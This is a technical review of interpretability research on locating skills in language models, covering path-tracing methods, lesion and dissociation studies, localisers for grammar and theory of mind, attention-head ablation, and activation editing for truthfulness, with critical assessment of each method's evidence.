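As a result, a circuit that contains only parts with a measurable effect on the output may not show where an intermediate step came from. In the Pythia circuit, a feature for numerical succession in layer 3 had no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on that feature's activity instead of on the output. The new graph ran from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained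 features for numbered citations, perhaps only because the prompts contained many such citations. A graph that included every dependence of this kind would soon become unreadable.

### Twenty-nine components per layer

MLPs make it hard to isolate a path in a transformer. Each head's share of the residual stream is easy to identify, but an MLP transforms the whole sum at once, and its output can't be cleanly divided among the heads that supplied the input. If a path runs through a head and then an MLP, removing that path can also change what the MLP contributes to every other path.

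Chen and colleagues therefore divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components:

| Component | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 1 | the layer's input, passed on unchanged |
| Attention | 12 | the output of each head |
| MLP | 1 | the MLP's response to the layer's input alone |
| Attention + MLP | 12 | the MLP's response to each head's output alone |
| Compensation | 2 | the difference between the MLP's response to the whole and the sum of its responses to the parts |
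| Bias | 1 | constant terms |

Paths run only through the components in the first four rows, of which each layer has 26. Each of these components has an edge to all 26 in every later layer, for a total of 44,616 edges.

The compensation terms make the sum exact. To see how, take an MLP that consists of one ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into 0. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function, but the same problem arises.) Let the layer's input contribute 3 and a head contribute −2:

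together: ReLU(3 − 2) = 1

apart: ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 + 0 = 3

compensation: 1 − 3 = −2

The three terms 3, 0 and −2 add up to the true output, 1. Chen and colleagues correctly call their decomposition lossless, but any function can be divided this way, because the compensation term is defined as whatever is left over.

This decomposition causes problems when we remove a path. Without the head, the real unit would receive 3 and output 3, so the head lowers the output by 2. But the head's own term in the decomposition is 0, so deleting it and leaving the compensation at −2 keeps the output at 1, as if the head had no effect. Recomputing the compensation gives the correct output, 3, but then removing the head also changes a term outside its own path. If we instead delete the layer's input and leave the compensation at −2, the output is −2, which a ReLU can't produce.

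So the compensation term keeps the interaction between the two inputs, but in a separate place that skill paths don't pass through. In this example, the head's entire effect is in that place.

The rescaling step before the MLP adds to the problem. The formulas for the attention-plus-MLP components apply this step to each head's output alone, which brings even a weak output up to a standard size. The MLP's input in these formulas is then much larger than what it actually receives from that head, and the compensation terms have to correct for the difference.

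### Counting the paths that survive

Chen and colleagues then prune the graph, using ACDC by default. They average over groups of ten texts rather than the whole dataset, so they get a set of circuits instead of one. To find the paths that belong to a skill, they compare each text's circuit with the circuits for two altered versions of the text.

One of their examples is "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 continues with "question". They distinguish three influences on this output:

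- The skill effect comes from the skill under study. Here the model copies the word that followed the earlier "a".
- The self effect comes from the last token alone, in the way that "Francis" suggests "Bacon" without any context. The "self text" is the control for this.
- The background effect comes from any other skills that the text calls for. The "background text" is the control for this.

Chen and colleagues then give each path a score, which they also call its skill effect:

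skill effect = (samples with the path in the original circuit and in neither control circuit) / (all samples)

Suppose a path appears in the original circuit for 90 of 100 samples, and also appears in at least one control circuit for 20 of those 90. Its skill effect is (90 − 20)/100, or 0.70. Paths with a skill effect above a threshold become skill paths. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 gave the best compromise between the number of paths, accuracy and closeness to the model's output.

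The name is misleading because this quantity is a frequency and doesn't measure how much a path changes the output. A path can score 1 even if its influence is tiny, as long as it is reliable, while a path that determines the answer in half the samples can't score above 0.5. An edge whose influence is just above the pruning threshold for the original text and just below it for the controls also counts as much as an edge whose influence disappears completely for the controls.

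The method also relies on the kind of test it was meant to improve on. A path is in a circuit only if all its edges are, and ACDC has already tested those edges one at a time by their influence on the output. If ACDC dropped one of two redundant routes, or a component whose influences cancel out, counting paths afterwards can't recover it. If ACDC keeps different routes for different groups of texts, each route's frequency falls, perhaps below the threshold. So the complaint about chains mostly still applies, although the control texts are a reasonable answer to the complaint about mixed skills.

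### What happens without the paths

Chen and colleagues don't require skill paths to reproduce the model's output. They argue that even a perfect set of paths would fail to do so, because the output depends on all three influences and skill paths carry only one. They rely instead on the exact decomposition, on earlier validation of the pruning methods, and on their own experiments.

This is a fair reason to drop the faithfulness test. However, as with attribution graphs, an exact decomposition is not evidence for any particular path. Researchers could still run a positive test by adding the signals from the skill paths to the model's run on a background text and checking whether the skill appears. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they inserted their heads' outputs into prompts that contained no addition.

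The main experiment removes paths and measures how often the model still gives its original output. It uses 500 samples for each of six sets. Four of the sets are for in-context learning: judging the sentiment of reviews, counting objects, answering factual questions, and reasoning about coloured objects. The last column gives the range over the paths for those four sets.

| Samples | Without 50 random paths | Without 500 random paths | Without previous-token paths | Without induction paths | Without in-context paths |
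|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Induction | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Sentiment | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Counting | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Factual questions | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.02 |

An earlier preprint of the paper has an identical removal table but describes a different pruning method.

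The six sets of skill paths contain between 325 and 622 paths each, so 500 random paths are a control of roughly the right size. Removing the 325 previous-token paths does more damage than removing 500 random ones, so they clearly matter to the output.

In the table, removing any skill's paths destroys performance on all six sets. Without the paths for counting objects, for instance, the model keeps its output on only 1% of the previous-token samples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the paths matter to one skill more than another.

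If inclusiveness is true, this experiment would almost certainly have produced the same result. Removing the previous-token paths would disable every skill built on them, and removing the in-context paths would remove the previous-token paths too. A better test would remove only the in-context paths that aren't also previous-token paths, and check whether the model still handles the previous-token samples. Naming a later year would also be a good control task, because Chen and colleagues regard it as unrelated to induction, but the removal table doesn't include it.

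The random paths are also a fairly weak control. Skill paths have to recur across most samples, and such common paths may well matter more to the model in general than random ones. Chen and colleagues report that some paths for background and self effects are also very common. Removing an equal number of those paths would show whether the skill paths are unusual in anything besides their frequency.

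A changed output also doesn't show whether the model has lost only the skill or can no longer process text at all. To address this, Chen and colleagues plot the outputs with t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions. After the removal, the outputs move away from the original ones and towards those for the control texts, as we would expect if the model had lost only the skill. But t-SNE keeps similar points together without reliably preserving distances, so the plot can't show how much else has changed.

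### Do complex skills lie deeper?

For stratification, Chen and colleagues list the components that receive more than ten skill paths. GPT-2 small's layers run from 0 to 11, and the listed components fall in these layers:

| Skill or sample set | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–6 | Layers 7–10 | Layer 11 | Median layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
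| Sentiment | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Counting | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Coloured objects | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

These results give the claim some support. Excluding layer 11, the previous-token components go no deeper than layer 2 and the induction components no deeper than layer 6, while all four in-context sets reach layer 10. But the median layer doesn't rise steadily from skill to skill. The median for sentiment is layer 3, shallower than the median for induction, and only the coloured-objects set has its median in the second half of the model. The in-context skills mostly extend over more layers.

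Chen and colleagues place the previous-token skill in layers 0 to 2, although two of its 14 listed components are in layer 11, the last layer. These two don't appear in their plots of the receiving components by layer, because the plots cover only layers 1 to 10. A component in the last layer may help produce the output for many skills, which would be worth investigating in a study that aims to separate them.

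Some stratification follows from the architecture. An induction head has to be in a later layer than its previous-token head, and any other skill that adds a step to an existing chain will also have that step in a later layer.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with four other pruning methods. The three skills separated clearly with ACDC, with a method that learns masks, and with one based on causal scrubbing. They separated less clearly with EAP and with edge pruning, another method that learns masks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first three methods are better at revealing stratification. They may be right, but their conclusion assumes that the skills are stratified, which the analysis was supposed to test.

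### Do complex skills contain simpler ones?

The evidence for inclusiveness is the overlap between skills. Chen and colleagues define the overlap of skill A with skill B as the share of A's edges that are also in B. Unlike IoU, this measure can change when A and B are swapped. The ranges below cover all five pruning methods, and "in-context" refers to the sentiment set.

| Overlap of A with B | Whole circuits | Skill paths |
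|---|---|---|
| Induction with previous-token | 0.05–0.19 | 0.67–0.79 |
| In-context with previous-token | 0.05–0.14 | 0.68–0.81 |
| In-context with induction | 0.15–0.18 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Later year with previous-token | 0.08–0.18 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Later year with induction | 0.05–0.15 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Later year with in-context | 0.05–0.12 | 0.05–0.14 |

Whole circuits overlap little in every case, but the skill paths found by comparing circuits with control texts overlap heavily between the three related skills. The later-year task's paths overlap heavily only with those of the previous-token skill. This pattern holds with all five pruning methods, so it isn't specific to ACDC. The low values in the last two rows make it unlikely that the filter returns the same general-purpose paths every time.

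However, the 74% overlap reported with ACDC is the share of induction edges that are also previous-token edges. To show that induction contains the previous-token skill, we would need the share of previous-token edges that are also induction edges, which could be much smaller. If induction had 100 edges, the previous-token skill had 1,000 and they shared 74, the reported overlap would still be 74%, but induction would contain only 7.4% of the previous-token edges.

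The other rows show that induction does not contain every previous-token edge. If it did, any edge that the later-year task shares with the previous-token skill would also be an induction edge. With ACDC, 68% of the later-year task's edges are in the previous-token skill but only 13% are in induction, so at least 55% are in the previous-token skill and not in induction. For the in-context skill, the figures are 81% and 63%, so at least 18% of its edges are in the previous-token skill and not in induction. The previous-token figure is higher in both cases with every pruning method, though one of the gaps is only one percentage point with EAP.

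The claim would seem better supported if the overlaps were shares of the simpler skill's edges, contrary to the paper's definition. With ACDC, 74% of the previous-token edges would then be in induction and 68% in the later-year task, so at least 42% would be in both. But only 13% of induction's edges could be in the later-year task, so induction would need more than three times as many edges as the previous-token skill. It has only 466 paths, compared with 325 for the previous-token skill. Paths can share edges, so these counts don't rule out the alternative reading, but they make it less plausible.

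The lists of receiving components allow a rough check of whether complex skills reuse parts of simpler ones. Of the 14 components on the previous-token list, five are also on the induction list, and between two and nine are on each of the in-context lists. Of the 11 on the induction list, six are on each of three in-context lists, and three are on the one for coloured objects. A component missing from a list may still receive up to ten paths, so the true overlap could be higher. On this evidence, complex skills reuse some of the parts of simpler ones. Researchers can test more directly whether a skill needs a simpler one by interfering with the simpler one during training.

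### A check against a known circuit

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object task, for which Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of the heads. They found paths for duplicate detection, the previous-token skill, induction, inhibition and name moving. The induction paths included the previous-token paths, and the inhibition paths included the induction paths, as in the published circuit.

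This is their best evidence for inclusion because it agrees with findings from another method, but it is quite limited. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads receive signals from the induction heads, so any path that follows this connection will contain a path to an induction head. The agreement suggests that the method can recover known connections between groups of heads, but not that the same paths carry out induction in other texts or that they leave out parts unrelated to the skill.

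The paper acknowledges three limits. The search takes on the order of 120,000 model runs for GPT-2 small, and that number grows with the square of the number of layers times the square of the number of components. The study covers only one model and a few skills. It also doesn't examine what the signals on a path represent, so Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why some texts fail to trigger a skill. They trace failures of complex skills to failures of simpler ones, but don't explain the simpler failures. Until the signals are understood, a skill path is a proposed route through the model that doesn't yet explain how the model performs the skill.

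### Removing one path at a time

Another method, Isolating Path Effects, measures what happens to the output when a single path is missing. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, take a path that runs from the input to the logits, such as a → b → c → logits. They remove a's output from b's input, but from nowhere else, and calculate how b's output changes. They pass only this change on to c, calculate how c's output changes in turn, and add that last change to the final residual stream:

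Δ_a = −f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

The function f is what a component computes, and x is the component's full input in the intact model. To replace the path's signal with a corrupted one instead of removing it, researchers start with the difference between a's corrupted and clean outputs. By contrast, when they patch a single edge from a to b, b's changed output can reach every later component, so the result combines the effects of many paths.

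This method needs no compensation term, because every component on the path still receives the rest of its normal input. In the ReLU example, removing the head's −2 raises the output from 1 to 3, which gives the correct effect of +2. Removing the 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Removing both also lowers it from 1 to 0, although the two separate effects add up to +1. Brunello and colleagues get the right effect for each path, but because the inputs interact, these effects need not add up to the paths' joint effect. Chen and colleagues' terms do add up exactly, but they can leave a head's effect out of its path.

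In a test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit that contained 97.5% of the components in the published circuit, but only 47.6% of its edges. Missing about half the connections between components is a serious gap for a method meant to trace routes. These percentages also don't penalise extra components, and a lower threshold lets in more of them.

Brunello and colleagues entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of ways to find circuits. One of its scores measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the version with corrupted signals scored 0.02, the same as patching single edges, while random circuits scored 0.75. The benchmark needs a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the total score of all the paths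 that use it. This discards the paths, so we can't tell from this result whether tracing whole paths gives a better explanation than ranking edges.

On Qwen-2.5, a model with more layers, the method scored 0.57 on the same task, closer to the 0.72 for random circuits than to the 0.01 for the best method. Brunello and colleagues suggest that their search found too few edges for a model of this size.

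There are far too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the logits and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect is above a threshold. This assumes that a complete path has no more effect than the part already found, which may not be true. If a head receives +2 from one component and −2 from another, its output may be close to zero, and the search would stop before finding either path. A lower threshold would find more of these paths, but the number of paths grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

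## Disabling or editing the parts where a skill is said to lie

In a lesion study, researchers ablate part of a language model and test what it can still do, much as neurologists study patients after brain damage. The results are easy to over-interpret. When Chen and colleagues removed the paths for any one of the skills they studied, the model failed on all the others too, so the failures didn't show that those paths served a particular skill. A drop in performance shows that the model needed the missing part for something in the task, which could be as general as reading the prompt.

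### Single and double dissociation

To find out whether a part belongs to one skill, researchers have to test at least two skills. Suppose that ablating part A lowers a model's score on arithmetic from 90% to 40% and leaves its score on verb agreement at 95%. This result, called a single dissociation, could mean that A belongs to arithmetic, or only that arithmetic is more fragile. If a sum takes several steps that must all go right, almost any damage of that size might affect arithmetic first. To rule this out, researchers need a part B whose ablation harms agreement but not arithmetic. The two results together are a double dissociation, which a difference in fragility can't explain.

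*Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes patients with brain lesions who can speak but not sing, and others, with lesions elsewhere, who can sing but not speak. Similar evidence supports the idea that the human brain has a network devoted to language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that damage to this network causes language deficits, and that studies of people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke or degeneration, show a strong dissociation between language and other kinds of thinking.

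Disabling parts of an artificial network sometimes harms one skill more than another, with no part showing the opposite effect. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) studies a network that repeats real and invented words, for which a cognitive theory proposes two separate routes. Switching off single units raised errors on both kinds of word by similar amounts, though slightly more on invented words. No unit caused more errors on real words than on invented ones, and the most damaging unit pushed error rates as high as 80% for both.

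A very large drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the removed parts serve only that skill, either. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports on 20 Italian language models that were recurrent networks, the type that preceded transformers. Removing three of a model's 1,300 units lowered accuracy on difficult cases of gender agreement to between 52% and 56%, close to guessing. These units clearly matter for agreement, but the drop doesn't show what else they do.

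Even a double dissociation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They disabled its transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 were needed for every game. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

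The chip that runs Donkey Kong and Space Invaders has no parts devoted to either game. Its transistors form simple devices such as adders, and a game presumably fails when it uses an operation that the missing transistor supported. Even so, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would together meet the definition of a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. In language models too, a double dissociation between two tasks is good evidence that they differ in some operation, but we may not be able to tell which one from the names of the tasks.

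### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) made this kind of comparison for circuits. It studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

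For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of nodes they kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and once with single MLP neurons, of which each model has between 229,376 and 350,208. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient.

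They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. For specificity, they zeroed circuits and compared the losses in accuracy:

gap(A) = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

Both terms measure the same task, so a task's fragility alone doesn't produce a gap between them. If every lesion ruins addition, for example, both terms are large and the gap is small. Positive gaps for all the tasks would be a graded form of double dissociation.

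| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits recur less, but the damage from ablating them is more specific to the task. For heads and MLPs, the gap between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and from ablating another's was similar when components were set to their mean values instead of zeroed (1.6 and 6.9 points), so zeroing doesn't explain the low specificity.

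The difference in specificity matches how much the circuits overlap. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. The component circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23.

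Some of this overlap is close to unavoidable. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, and a circuit is the top 10%, or about 23 components. Any two circuits of 23 MLPs must share at least 20, which gives an IoU of at least 20/26, or 0.77. A model that has lost most of its MLPs will also probably fail at every task, which leaves little room for a gap. The result is a strong reason for caution about circuits of this kind, but it doesn't show that attention heads are equally unspecific.

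In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. These components look general-purpose, although Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLPs do.

They also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For this test, a component counted as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuit for every prompt. For five of the six tasks, removing these exclusive components harmed the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

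The neuron results come closer to what we would want from a skill's own circuit, but they also have weaknesses. A neuron circuit covers under 5% of the neurons that matter most on a typical prompt, so it can't describe how the model handles that prompt. The tasks also differ in vocabulary, so a neuron that merely responds to digits would look specific to addition if the other tasks are about colours and science. Subtraction or copying a number would be a harder control for addition. When the researchers ablated the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task, performance on that task didn't drop at all, so the circuit isn't necessary for it. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits.

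### Localisers and the language network

Another way to choose what to ablate comes from brain imaging. To find the regions that handle language, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and while they read lists of non-words, then keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this contrast, called a localiser, to language models in 2024. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), they selected the units that best told sentences from non-words, and ablating those units harmed language performance more than ablating the same number of other units. This suggested that models have a language network too.

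A localiser picks units by how they respond, whereas a circuit search picks them by their estimated effect on the output. With a localiser, all the causal evidence therefore has to come from the ablation. That evidence is weak if the localiser has picked outlier neurons, whose activations are so large that disturbing them can ruin a model's performance in general. Random units seldom include such neurons, so ablating the localiser's units will harm language more than ablating random ones, but it may harm everything else as well. A fairer comparison would ablate units with equally large activations that don't distinguish sentences from non-words, and would test skills other than language. Circuits don't indicate a single language network either, since Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks.

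Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied single points of grammar rather than language as a whole. Their main dataset, BLiMP, has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after a given layer, so zeroing it erases everything the earlier components added to it.

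When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and ran the localiser on each half, the two sets of units shared between 63% and 95% of their members, so the selection was stable. Zeroing the units had a modest effect, lowering accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 0.76 in DeepSeek, so in at least one model there is little sign that the units matter.

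The study includes a control for outliers. The researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half "ungrammatical" and ran the localiser again. The units selected from two halves of this fake dataset overlapped by 1.03%, about what chance would give. They argue that outliers would have produced a high overlap. However, the localiser's statistic divides the difference between the two groups by how much the unit varies, so a large activation gives a unit no advantage when the labels are random. An outlier that does respond to grammar would pass this control and still cause general damage when zeroed. Better evidence that outliers don't explain the result is that replacing the units' activations with averages, which keeps the constant part of an outlier's signal, also did more harm than ablating random units.

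The main finding is that agreement phenomena share more units with each other than with other grammatical phenomena. Pairs of phenomena within determiner–noun agreement ("these books") shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% within subject–verb agreement and 23% within agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Pairs from two different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% on average, while pairs of an agreement phenomenon and another grammatical phenomenon shared 6% to 8%. Phenomena within some traditional categories, such as quantifiers, shared almost no units. No unit was in the selected 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma was selected for 52 of them.

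This suggests that agreement is a real category for these models, but one comparison weakens the case. The researchers also replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest average overlap between types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a changed or unexpected word rather than to agreement.

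The pattern also appeared in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma, agreement phenomena in Russian and English shared 10% of their units on average, and those in Chinese and English shared 2%. A larger comparison of subject–verb agreement in 57 languages found more overlap between languages with similar syntax.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that phenomena share units is mainly correlational. They showed that ablating the units selected for a phenomenon can harm performance on it, and separately that the units selected for different phenomena overlap. A lesion test of sharing would ablate only the units that subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement have in common. If the models use these units for agreement in general, performance should drop on both, and on agreement between pronouns and nouns, but not on quantifiers.

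### Theory of mind and pragmatics

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one skill's units on another skill. They asked whether language models use the same machinery for theory of mind and pragmatics. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Pragmatics is the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because generally better models do better at both.

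The researchers built localisers from two kinds of story. In one story, a man leaves his keys in a bowl, someone moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look first. A control story also contains outdated information, but in a printed bus timetable rather than in someone's mind. In 20 models, they zeroed up to 1% of the units, choosing those that best separated the two kinds of story. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of the units that responded least to the difference.

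The researchers combined the results across all models and localisers in a statistical model. On its scale, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 and pragmatic performance by 0.30. These effects were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those of the control ablation, so most of the damage also occurred when the researchers removed units that had little to do with the stories.

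The evidence for specificity is weaker still. On two benchmarks for general language ability, BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated drop was 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.35. That interval includes both zero and the drops for theory of mind and pragmatics. The direct comparison between pragmatics and general language was also inconclusive, so the results don't yet show a single dissociation.

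Only three of the eight localisers picked out units whose ablation clearly harmed both skills more than the controls did. The plain version of the communicative-intentions localiser, which should have been the closest to pragmatics, was not one of them. Ablating the units from two of the successful localisers also affected entity tracking similarly, which is the ability to follow where things are and what happens to them. A model that loses track of a man's keys can't say where he will look for them, whether or not it represents his beliefs. The overlap between the two skills that Tsvilodub and colleagues found may therefore come from this more basic skill, as they suggest.

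### A handful of heads for arithmetic

Disabling attention heads gives clearer results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched six Llama and Qwen models for the five heads whose removal most harms a skill. They removed a head by zeroing its output. Permanently setting its output weights to zero has the same effect, so the result also applies to a small edit of the weights.

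Trying every head in turn is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and choosing five one after another takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead zero many heads at once, in different random combinations, and work out each head's effect from the results:

y = Φx + ε

Each row of the table Φ records which heads were off in one evaluation, y holds the resulting scores, x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is the error. With fewer evaluations than heads, many values of x would fit, so the method adds a penalty on the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. If only k of N heads matter, on the order of k log(N/k) evaluations should be enough in theory, and in practice 100 to 400 worked quite well. The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, which isn't true of heads that back each other up, like GPT-2's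 name movers.

The table shows the drop in percentage points after removing the five heads. Each figure in brackets is the average drop on four general benchmarks.

| Skill | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 40.6 (1.0) | 60.5 (1.0) |
| Writing code | 11.7 (0.7) | 34.9 (3.7) |
| Swearing | 80.0 (0.5) | 61.2 (0.3) |
| Rhyming | 18.3 (2.7) | 27.7 (3.6) |

These contrasts are far sharper than those for whole circuits, partly because of how the heads were selected. The search also found "universal heads", which matter for many tasks, but the researchers left them out of the sets. Removing one such head in Llama-3.1-8B's second layer lowered maths scores by 81.3 points, code scores by 63.4 and general scores by 37.9. So maths depends both on heads that are fairly specific to it and on heads that are also used for other tasks. The specific heads aren't enough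 on their own, since the model performed poorly when the researchers kept them but removed most of the others.

General benchmarks are also a fairly easy control to pass. For a double dissociation between maths and code, removing the heads for either skill would have to leave the other intact. Bair and colleagues do report that removing the maths heads from Llama left other tasks relatively unaffected.

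Two further findings support the location of the maths heads. Disabling the heads that the method found with worded maths problems also cut accuracy on plain sums by 60.2 points, so their role doesn't depend on one dataset's wording. Two of these heads account for most of the drop, and an earlier study of arithmetic had already identified the same two. It found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This agreement with an independent account of what the heads do is much better evidence than the drop alone.

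In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head brought the score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, down to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam with the same format, fell to the same level, but removing the head left three of the general benchmarks intact. Bair and colleagues think that the head handles knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. Without the MMLU result, a researcher might have labelled it a store of dangerous knowledge.

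### Removing heads to improve a skill

If a drop in performance after removing a head shows that the model relies on it, a gain should show that the head interferes with the task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for heads whose removal improves performance on a task. They tested each head alone, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of them. They then tested the chosen combination on questions they hadn't used in the search.

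Accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task. SmolLM3 gained the most, rising from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic with at most three attention heads removed. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on the same task, and most of the other gains were under three percentage points.

It would be wrong to conclude that these heads are simply defective. Nguyen and colleagues prove that successful training can produce such heads in a toy model with three attention heads and two tasks. The tasks disagree about one input feature, U, which takes the values +1 and −1. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to multiply U by a number a. The model has to use a single coefficient w for both tasks, so the errors that come from U are

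error on A = w²

error on B = (w − a)²

The sum is smallest at w = a/2. If a = 2, then w = 1 and each task has an error of 1. Training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one head. With probability 4/9, the head that carries U carries neither of the features that the two tasks need for the rest of their answers. Removing this head then sets w to 0, which lowers the error on A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on B from 1 to 4. The head looks harmful if only task A is tested, even though keeping it gives the smallest sum.

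Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the toy model explains the gains in real models, but it does show why a removal that improves performance needs the same controls as one that harms it. The gains they report for real models are on the task that guided the search. If real models behave like the toy model, the same removals may have made them worse at some other skill.

### Editing as evidence for a location

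Researchers can also change a part of the model and see whether a skill appears or improves. In an early example, as Bair and colleagues describe it, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on particular language tasks, found small sets of neurons critical to the new skill, and grafted these into models without the fine-tuning, which transferred the skill. A successful graft shows that the change is sufficient to produce the skill, which an ablation can't show. Even so, the skill may not be located in those neurons.

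Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference for truthfulness, which is a behaviour rather than a language skill, although the logic is the same. They started from an earlier method for making a model answer more truthfully. That method trains a simple classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads where the classifier does best. It then adds a vector to the output of each selected head:

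new stream = old stream + α Σ W_h θ_h

Here θ_h is the average difference between the head's outputs for true and false answers, scaled by how much they vary. W_h is the head's output weights, and α sets the strength of the edit. Editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be convincing evidence that the selected heads hold the model's representation of truth.

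But the comparison favours the selected heads, because the same activations determine both where to edit and what to add. If a head's outputs for true and false answers hardly differ, the vector calculated from them is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location by training the added vector directly on pairs of true and false answers and letting its strength vary with the input. The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as fine-tuning output weights across the whole model, and it was often just as good at 16 random heads.

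They then edited one head at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five could each match the fine-tuned model, and the classifiers had not done well on any of those five. If truthfulness were located wherever an edit can control it, it would be in at least five separate places. The originally selected heads kept a slight advantage only in multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

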